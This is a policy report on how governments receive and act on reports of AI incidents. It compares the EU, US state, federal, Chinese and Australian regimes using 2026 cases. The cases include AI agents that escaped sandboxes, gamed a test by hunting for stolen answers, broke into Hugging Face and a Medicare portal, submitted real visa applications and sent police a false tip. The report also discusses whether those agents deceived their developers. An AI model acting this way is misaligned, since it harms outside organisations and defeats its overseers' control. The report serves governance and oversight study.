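# Incident reporting, escalation and binding decisions on harms from AI: how public bodies can build the system

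## What an incident system does, and which ones exist for AI

An AI incident system is the rules, offices and routines through which a public body learns that an AI system has caused harm, or nearly has, and makes sure someone corrects the cause. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and drug makers have worked under similar systems for decades. Those for AI are recent and incomplete. China's first rules took effect in 2023, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed its law on the most capable models in 2025.

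### The chain of tasks

A small case from 2026 involves every task an incident system has to perform. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

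An incident system first needs someone to notice an event and report it. Anthropic noticed this one only in late September. It told the State Department on 8 October, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The next step is grading, which means judging how serious the event is. A department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems, which suggests a minor event, but a model leaving its test environment for months without anyone noticing suggests a more serious one.

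Escalation means moving a case to a higher authority. In this case Anthropic did that itself by contacting the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force of senior officials. (The US government has called all AI "super intelligence" since September 2026.) Anthropic also investigated the case and published its own account on 9 October. The next step is a decision about what the company must do. The task force told Anthropic that it expected full transparency and help for anyone harmed, and that notification and remediation were "not optional". This was closer to a stern request than an order, because the task force named no penalty and no means of enforcement.

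The last task is correction. A week later, the federal standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary guidance on it. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), they ask companies to verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume work. The guidance describes the same chain from the company's side, in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

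The visa case went through all seven tasks, but the company did most of them, and no public body used a power to compel.

### The basic terms

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for any event in which AI caused harm or could have. An incident is a harm event if the harm occurred and a near miss if it did not. The paper distinguishes incidents from hazards, which are flaws that have not yet led to any such event.

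By that definition, the visa applications were a near miss. Under the federal guidance, a "control incident" happens when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa case looks a lot like a control incident. The guidance reserves "near miss" for an event that only threatened to become one. The first definition of a near miss therefore concerns how close an event came to harm, and the federal one how close it came to loss of control, so pooling reports that use both would produce meaningless statistics.

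In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions of an AI incident and found that some include harm that never occurred, while others, including the EU's, are based mainly on harm that did. Wei and Heim's broad definition is more useful for designing an incident system because it leaves open which incidents people must report.

A developer builds the model or system. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses it in its own work. One company can be both, and Wei and Heim note that most model developers also run the services people use to reach their models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually define the category by the amount of computation used in training. An agent is an AI system that acts by itself to reach a goal. It is typically a model plus software that gives it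 tools such as a web browser.

The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), written after a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, lists them among the matters that need clarifying.

### Learning and accountability

Public bodies collect incident reports to learn what went wrong, so that the same company and others can prevent a repeat, and to hold somebody accountable for harm, through a penalty or an order to fix the problem. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine US industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and concluded that a single system rarely serves both purposes.

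Learning and accountability call for opposite designs. Learning requires many reports, most of them about events that hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Few people will volunteer such reports to an office that can fine them. Accountability requires an office with that power, a legal duty to report severe cases, and reporters whom investigators can identify and question.

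Aviation separates the collection of voluntary reports from regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, handed its voluntary reporting system to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate them. That system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied the arrangement, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. A neutral recipient evidently helps, but companies also have to see some benefit in taking part.

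Punitive reporting channels can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Firms probably became more careful, which improved safety without much shared learning.

AI incident reporting already involves a tension between sharing lessons and creating legal risk. As Hoefer points out, a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information can help engineers elsewhere prevent the next failure, but it can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case.

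Wei and Heim propose building several systems, each with one purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar view by drawing on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. It recommends mandatory reporting for certain organisations, a voluntary channel beside it, an easy way for the public to report, and an independent agency to investigate significant cases. California's law comes closer to combining purposes in one system. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence for future policy while giving government the means to check what companies claim. Wei and Heim's finding does not rule this out. It is based on existing systems and the literature on them, so it is much better evidence of what regulators have tended to build than of what could work.

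Purpose is the first of seven dimensions in which, on their account, reporting systems differ:

- The policy goal is either learning or accountability.
- The actors are the people and organisations that send reports (companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders) and those that receive them.
- The type of incident is safety, where the system does harm, rights, where it violates someone's legal or human rights, or security, where somebody attacks the system.
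- The level of risk materialisation is how far matters have gone, from a hazard, through a situation that exposes it to the outside world, to a near miss or a harm event.
- Enforcement is the difference between a legal duty to report and an invitation.
- Anonymity settles who knows the reporter's identity: everyone, only the recipient, or nobody but the reporter.
- Post-reporting actions are what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information within the industry, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

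These choices tend to go together. Most systems for learning are voluntary and protect the reporter, and they are often run by a body that is not a regulator. Systems for accountability usually impose a duty to report severe harm to a regulator.

### Who receives reports about AI

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test. The EU, three US states and China do impose legal reporting duties. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts only the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. It omits two Chinese rules from 2023, one on generative AI services and one on deepfakes, which the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. California's statute, as published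 on the legal site Counsel Stack, requires the office that receives reports to review those from developers and allows it to review those from the public.

The table shows the main recipients as of December 2026, including two states whose laws start to apply in January 2027.

| Receiving body | What it is meant to receive | Can it compel anything? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (part of the European Commission) | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, from their developers | Yes. It has opened an investigation of OpenAI |
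| Market surveillance authorities in EU countries | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Yes. They can restrict or withdraw a product |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, from frontier developers; also reports from the public | Developers must report; the office's task is to review reports, and it may pass them on |
| State authorities in New York and Illinois | Essentially the same events as in California | Developers must report from January 2027 |
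| NIST, NSA and CISA (US federal) | Control incidents and near misses | No. Reporting is voluntary |
| White House Super Intelligence Force (US federal) | Any incident involving a company's models | It says so, but named no penalty when it announced the demand |
| Cyberspace Administration of China and other Chinese authorities | Illegal content and misuse, from AI service providers | Yes. Providers must stop the content and report it |
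| AI Incident Database and OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (public databases) | News reports; the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from anyone | No |

The duties in the table leave gaps. China's duties cover content and misuse, so they may not apply to an agent that breaks into a computer system. The state laws cover only frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that much of the danger now lies elsewhere. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which freely available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. No frontier developer would have been able to notice the worm or report it.

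*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the public learned of the 2026 agent breakouts through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached and government evaluators. The public did not learn of them through the reporting duties, even those on frontier developers.

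The public databases fill some of the gap and now hold thousands of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues warn that they rely on news coverage and so favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The databases mostly miss slow or diffuse harm. The count may rise because of more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone.

### Why aviation and nuclear power are the models, and where AI differs

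Proposals for AI borrow most readily from aviation and nuclear power. Both sectors collect reports of minor events to help prevent rare but very harmful accidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups them with frontier AI and high-risk biological research as sectors whose failures could threaten national security. Both also have institutions ready to copy. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. A separate US board investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate, which Wei and Heim say makes companies more willing to take part. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps three reporting systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

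Much of the writing that compares AI to nuclear technology is about bombs, so the comparison needs some care. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four areas, only one of which is domestic safety regulation. The analogy's popularity is therefore weak evidence that the way reactor operators report faults would suit AI developers. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Four differences between the fields seem most likely to produce such lessons.

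Every organisation that uses the same version of a model depends on the same trained system, so a weakness that appears in one place exists in all of them. Aviation has a milder form of this problem, since a design fault affects every aircraft of a type, but most aircraft accidents also depend on the weather, the crew or the condition of the individual aircraft. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many, and nobody has settled the question. Identical copies also need not fail at the same time. Wei and Heim stress that AI failures are probabilistic, so a test passed at one site is weak evidence of how the model will behave at the next.

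The developer holds much of the evidence. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage that a public investigator can collect, but an AI incident leaves mostly logs on a company's servers. In July 2026 another Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police already had the tip, but Anthropic held the records that tied it to a model. Cloud providers and firms that build on a model also have some evidence. GovAI describes the investigations so far as voluntary and limited, with important questions still unanswered.

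People can disagree about what caused an AI incident. An agent may cross a boundary because an attacker planted instructions in a web page it read, or it may do so without any such instructions. The harm can look the same from outside, but the federal guidance treats only the second case as a control incident. Investigators need detailed logs and an agreed method of analysis to tell the two apart, and Wei and Heim call the investigation of AI incidents immature. Sidhu and colleagues found several competing schemes for classifying incidents, so reasonable people can classify the same event differently. Hatz adds that experts disagree about the size of the risks, which makes it harder to agree on how much investigation an event deserves.

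Finally, a developer can replace an AI model, its instructions or its safeguards within days, so the version that failed may be out of use before an investigator asks for it. Aircraft and reactor designs stay in service for decades, so operators can still use the advice from a slow and thorough inquiry. Once an AI developer has found a fault and a remedy, though, it can update every copy it hosts at the same time, which no aircraft maker can do. It cannot update models that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

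## Two breaches by AI agents in 2026, and how governments learned of them

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, had not told them to. In June an agent entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a group of agents entered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The public learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach eight days after it ended. The Medicare breach was much smaller, but the Australian prime minister's office learned of it three months after it happened.

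### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox and searched for the answers to the test, which led them to Hugging Face. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

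Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from its own review, as reported in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the security test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
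| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service. They take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | Agents begin using accounts and systems at other companies |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
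| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the test down within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its part |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the experimental model |

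The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach puts the total at about 17,600 separate actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets the company offers to the public.

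The agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. Even a report filed within a day of that first step would have reached a public body too late to prevent most of the damage. The earlier warnings gave more time. The discovery of 5 July came six days before the entry into Hugging Face's production systems, and the June alert came two weeks before it.

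On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run had already used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. The May event is the first confirmed case in the report of OpenAI's agents writing to an outside platform.

### Who heard about it

OpenAI told other companies quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the damage to its internal service, it reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. Reporting a flaw to the maker is standard practice in cybersecurity, which probably explains the speed. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

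In a 28 July update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services in the Hugging Face incident, plus a few more in other tests, and that it was notifying the owners of those services directly. The agents had only read data in two of the four accounts and had used the other two to store data or pass on traffic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies one of the outside victims as a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform.

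OpenAI's accounts do not show whether law enforcement, the EU AI Office, the White House or California learned of its role before the public did. In the July statement and its updates, OpenAI named no police force, regulator or other public authority that it had informed. In the technical report's chapter on the initial response, it described working with lawyers, security consultants, outside researchers and the affected companies, but again named no authority. This is weak evidence that OpenAI told none, because companies can notify authorities without announcing it. Any of these public bodies that had no private notice could have learned of OpenAI's role from a company blog post.

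Later statements do not settle the matter. On 5 September OpenAI said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on such events, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* left open whether the AI Office was one of them. It also reports that 15 US states had demanded that evidence be preserved, and that California's attorney general was investigating. State officials therefore knew of the breach by then, but not necessarily from OpenAI. The White House task force demanded incident reports only in October, after Anthropic's visa applications came to light.

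OpenAI made the September statement because of another incident, which it had not disclosed. Earlier in the year, a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after the news agency Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, which is narrower than denying that anyone had. The wiki was dormant, so probably nobody was watching it who could have raised the alarm, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion within about a day of discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. The wiki case is therefore a better test of what a company discloses when no victim has spoken first.

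### The Medicare breach

The Australian breach began when OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. When the model had difficulty finding the figures, it gained non-public access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. It ran commands and wrote files there, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to an OpenAI statement reported in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

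OpenAI's models had also visited the websites of three other Australian bodies. At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a model obtained configuration data and logs through a public mapping tool. Agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of Victoria's health department, and OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information was meant to be accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and apparently obtained only public data. OpenAI disclosed all four events together, though they differed considerably in seriousness.

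OpenAI did not discover the June breach until August, when the Hugging Face breach prompted a review of billions of past training and test runs. Much of what followed is unusually well documented, because in November an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them. The evidence is weaker for two of the steps below, the notice to the signals directorate and the first request to OpenAI, because it comes from reporting by The Guardian as relayed in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Bot Mutiny.

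| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal (18 June in the US) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | After the weekend, staff start to verify the flaw, and the agency's security chief alerts other technology executives |
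| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has made the breach public at the United Nations in New York |
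| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days. At least 29 more passed before Services Australia learned of it, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the time before discovery, which depends on how closely a developer monitors its own agents.

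The email described what the model had done, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within two working days of starting its checks. But OpenAI called the event a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for members of the public who find weaknesses. Those people have usually done no harm and owe the agency nothing further, whereas OpenAI's model had already used the flaw to get in. The label and the choice of inbox gave the agency good reason to treat the email as a routine tip, and to put verifying the flaw ahead of warning ministers.

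In the email, OpenAI also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but at the end of September it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency relying on the email could have left stolen credentials in use for almost three weeks.

### The Australian response

Prime Minister Albanese criticised OpenAI's handling of the breach when the government revealed it, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). By 29 September, after OpenAI had apologised, he called the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the disclosure, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

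The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. Information Age adds that the breach strengthened the case for dedicated AI safety legislation, which the government wants to introduce in 2027. None of these steps required OpenAI to change anything, but the company announced its own corrections, including tighter network restrictions and wider monitoring of its research systems. OpenAI also controlled when the breach would be announced, even after the government knew about it, and the tabled messages show government staff worrying that the company would announce it before ministers were ready.

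### OpenAI's account of its own failings

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company should have handled its response to the Australian breaches better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Sydney hearing that the response had not been good enough and that the breaches should never have happened (The News International, *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's explanation, OpenAI had planned to finish investigating before it sent the agencies a full report, and it now accepts that it should have shared its early results.

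Waiting to report can be reasonable, because early reports are often wrong and false alarms waste an agency's time, but OpenAI took four weeks and still got the point about credentials wrong. When the company promised on 5 September to publish a framework for reporting escaped agents, its security team had had the Medicare breach on record for more than three weeks, and Services Australia had heard nothing.

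According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at OpenAI had seen the warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or did not understand what it meant. They treated the event as damage to a piece of software, repaired the software and let the tests resume. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop a test. The plan includes notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention notifying public authorities.

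### Where each chain broke

| Task | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The victim detected the intrusion within days. OpenAI had three earlier warnings and did not understand them | Failed for up to 54 days, until OpenAI reviewed old runs |
| Attribution | Failed at first. Four days passed between the victim's disclosure and the link to OpenAI | Worked. OpenAI traced the breach to its own model |
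| Notice | Worked between companies. OpenAI's accounts record no notice to a public authority | Failed. OpenAI waited at least 29 days and gave incomplete information |
| Routing | Not tested, as far as the public record shows | Failed twice, at the public inbox and on the way up to ministers |
| Decision | OpenAI stopped the test and the model itself, but only after the harm | The government ordered a review, and OpenAI chose its own corrections |

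Tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its source depended partly on luck. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that on 16 July the company knew an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model had powered the system or whether any company was hosting it. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in touch the next day without realising that they had the same problem. The alert of 19 July then led OpenAI to investigate a fresh attack by agents on its own systems, and it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced, and had an OpenAI server name in its own records. Without the attack on OpenAI that day, the companies could have taken much longer to connect the two incidents.

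A public body with reports from both companies might have made the connection sooner. But it would have needed OpenAI to report the events of 5 July, and the leaders handling them saw nothing that concerned anyone outside the company except the software's maker.

Hugging Face's decision to publish early probably helped more than any other step. It let OpenAI compare its own evidence with Hugging Face's account, and the breach described there led OpenAI to search its past runs. Without that search, the Medicare breach might never have become known.

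## Deciding which events must be reported

OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. How a law defines a reportable event determines whether it required OpenAI to report those signs, or even the breach itself. Existing definitions differ mainly in how much harm must already have happened and whether they cover models that developers are still testing.

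### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
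- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets most of the other terms. Under the draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if a human decision came in between. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result, any resulting injury to the patient counts. Harm counts only if people were using the system as intended or misusing it in a foreseeable way.

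The infrastructure threshold is high. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include damage that forces an operator to rebuild physical infrastructure and the permanent loss of patient records. By that standard, a two-day blackout that leaves the grid intact would not have to be reported unless it also hurt people or caused another listed harm.

The Commission also reads the fundamental-rights outcome narrowly. The Act does not require such a breach to be serious, but the draft guidance limits reporting to breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. Its examples of reportable breaches include a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender. The guidance also uses a single wrongly refused loan to illustrate indirect harm, but one such refusal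 would probably not be reportable under this limit.

This guidance covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", fall under Article 55. That article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires their developers to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

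The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. Its reportable events include a "serious cybersecurity breach", which covers cyberattacks and the removal of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether an intruder takes them or the model copies itself out. Signatories must also report an event when they suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model led to it.

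The code's glossary weakens this addition by giving precedence to the Act's definition of any term that also appears in Article 3. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists four outcomes, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. A signatory could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the four.

OpenAI's filings show how uncertain the reporting threshold is. It reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki to the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although nobody has shown measurable harm there. It filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not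 entirely clear on how serious an event must be before it has to be reported.

### Which EU duties apply now

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the definition of a serious incident alone but changed the timetable for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

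| Type of AI | When the main rules apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment, education or access to essential services | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

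The dates for general-purpose models come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* stresses that the amendments did not postpone the rules for these models.

It is less clear whether the reporting duty for high-risk systems now applies. The duty probably has no effect yet, because the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. But a strict reader could conclude that the duty has applied since August 2026, because it is in Article 73, in a different chapter.

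Even after 2027, the duty will be narrower in some sectors. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, makers of AI medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The same applies to developers of stand-alone high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. If a diagnostic device injured a patient, its maker would report the injury through the existing system for medical devices.

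### The American definitions

California, New York and Illinois use one definition of a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote California's version, which has four categories:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
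- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under California's definition, which the final version of New York's law adopted, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An earlier version of New York's law referred instead to "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

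The federal guidance of October 2026 focuses on what an agent did, whatever the result. Under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident requires significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the scope of a task or maintain human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident can happen in development, evaluation or use. Actions are "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

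The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an AI agent that makes an unauthorised payment would qualify. Reporting is voluntary, so the definition does not require anyone to report.

Australia can still decide which events must be reported, since its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If it copied the state definition, it would probably exclude the Medicare breach, which injured nobody.

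### Five events compared

The table applies these tests to the Hugging Face breach and four hypothetical events. Several answers depend on interpretation.

| Event | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems (once the rules apply) | California, New York, Illinois | US federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Probably, though the main model was unreleased | No | Doubtful | Control incident |
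| Theft of model weights, with nobody hurt | Yes under the code, unclear under the Act | No | No | Only if an agent took them uninstructed |
| A death linked to a chatbot | Yes, if a causal link is reasonably likely | Only if the chatbot has a high-risk use | Probably not | Probably not |
| A benefits system biased against an ethnic group | Only if such a model contributed to the bias | Yes, if the effect is large-scale | No | No |
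| An agent tries to escape a test and staff stop it | No | No | Only if it deceived the developer and showed a greater catastrophic risk | Control near-miss, or an incident if it broke a control |

The state laws clearly cover none of the five. Their treatment of stolen weights is the hardest to defend, because a thief with the weights can run a frontier model without its safeguards, and by the time anyone is injured, it is too late to contain the theft.

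The federal definition covers agents that go beyond their instructions, so it may miss a biased benefits system that does exactly what its operator set it up to do. The EU's outcome-based test suits that case better. It also suits the chatbot death in principle, but it can be very hard to show that someone would probably have lived without the chatbot.

### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable in the states

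Soon after the breach became public, Arnold and Llerena of the legal research group LawAI checked it against the state definition. Only California's law was in force at the time. They point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three of its categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The remaining category, deception by a model, has several elements that must all be present.

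The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and the public reports in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Deception is hard to establish if it depends on an AI agent's intentions.

The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated, but the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so they consider this element arguably met.

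The hardest requirement to meet is that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach showed that agents could attack a company without human direction. But most improvements in AI capability raise the potential consequences of what agents do, and the financial damage here was limited. Arnold and Llerena think the event fell far short of the mass injury or destruction the law describes.

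OpenAI published its technical report a month after the analysis. More evidence about the agents' behavior could change the conclusion about deception, but it would help less in determining how much catastrophic risk had increased.

More generally, they object that the law makes a company judge matters that only an investigation could settle. Reports are supposed to supply the information needed to decide whether a model deceived anyone or whether the danger has grown. Under the state definition, a company that is unsure about either has a reason not to report.

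### Why it probably was reportable in the EU, and the next one may not be

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. They also report that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office.

The agents took over servers and copied data. None of the Act's four outcomes fits this neatly, but the code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits much better. OpenAI has signed the code in full.

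A bigger uncertainty is whether the Act covers the model at all. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), explains how three of the Act's definitions combine. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU for distribution or use. Together these definitions appear to leave a model outside the reporting duty until its developer releases it.

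OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, so the AI Office can attach the reporting duty to a released model. If only an unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it owed no report. That would be an odd result, because the danger to Hugging Face did not depend on whether the models had been released.

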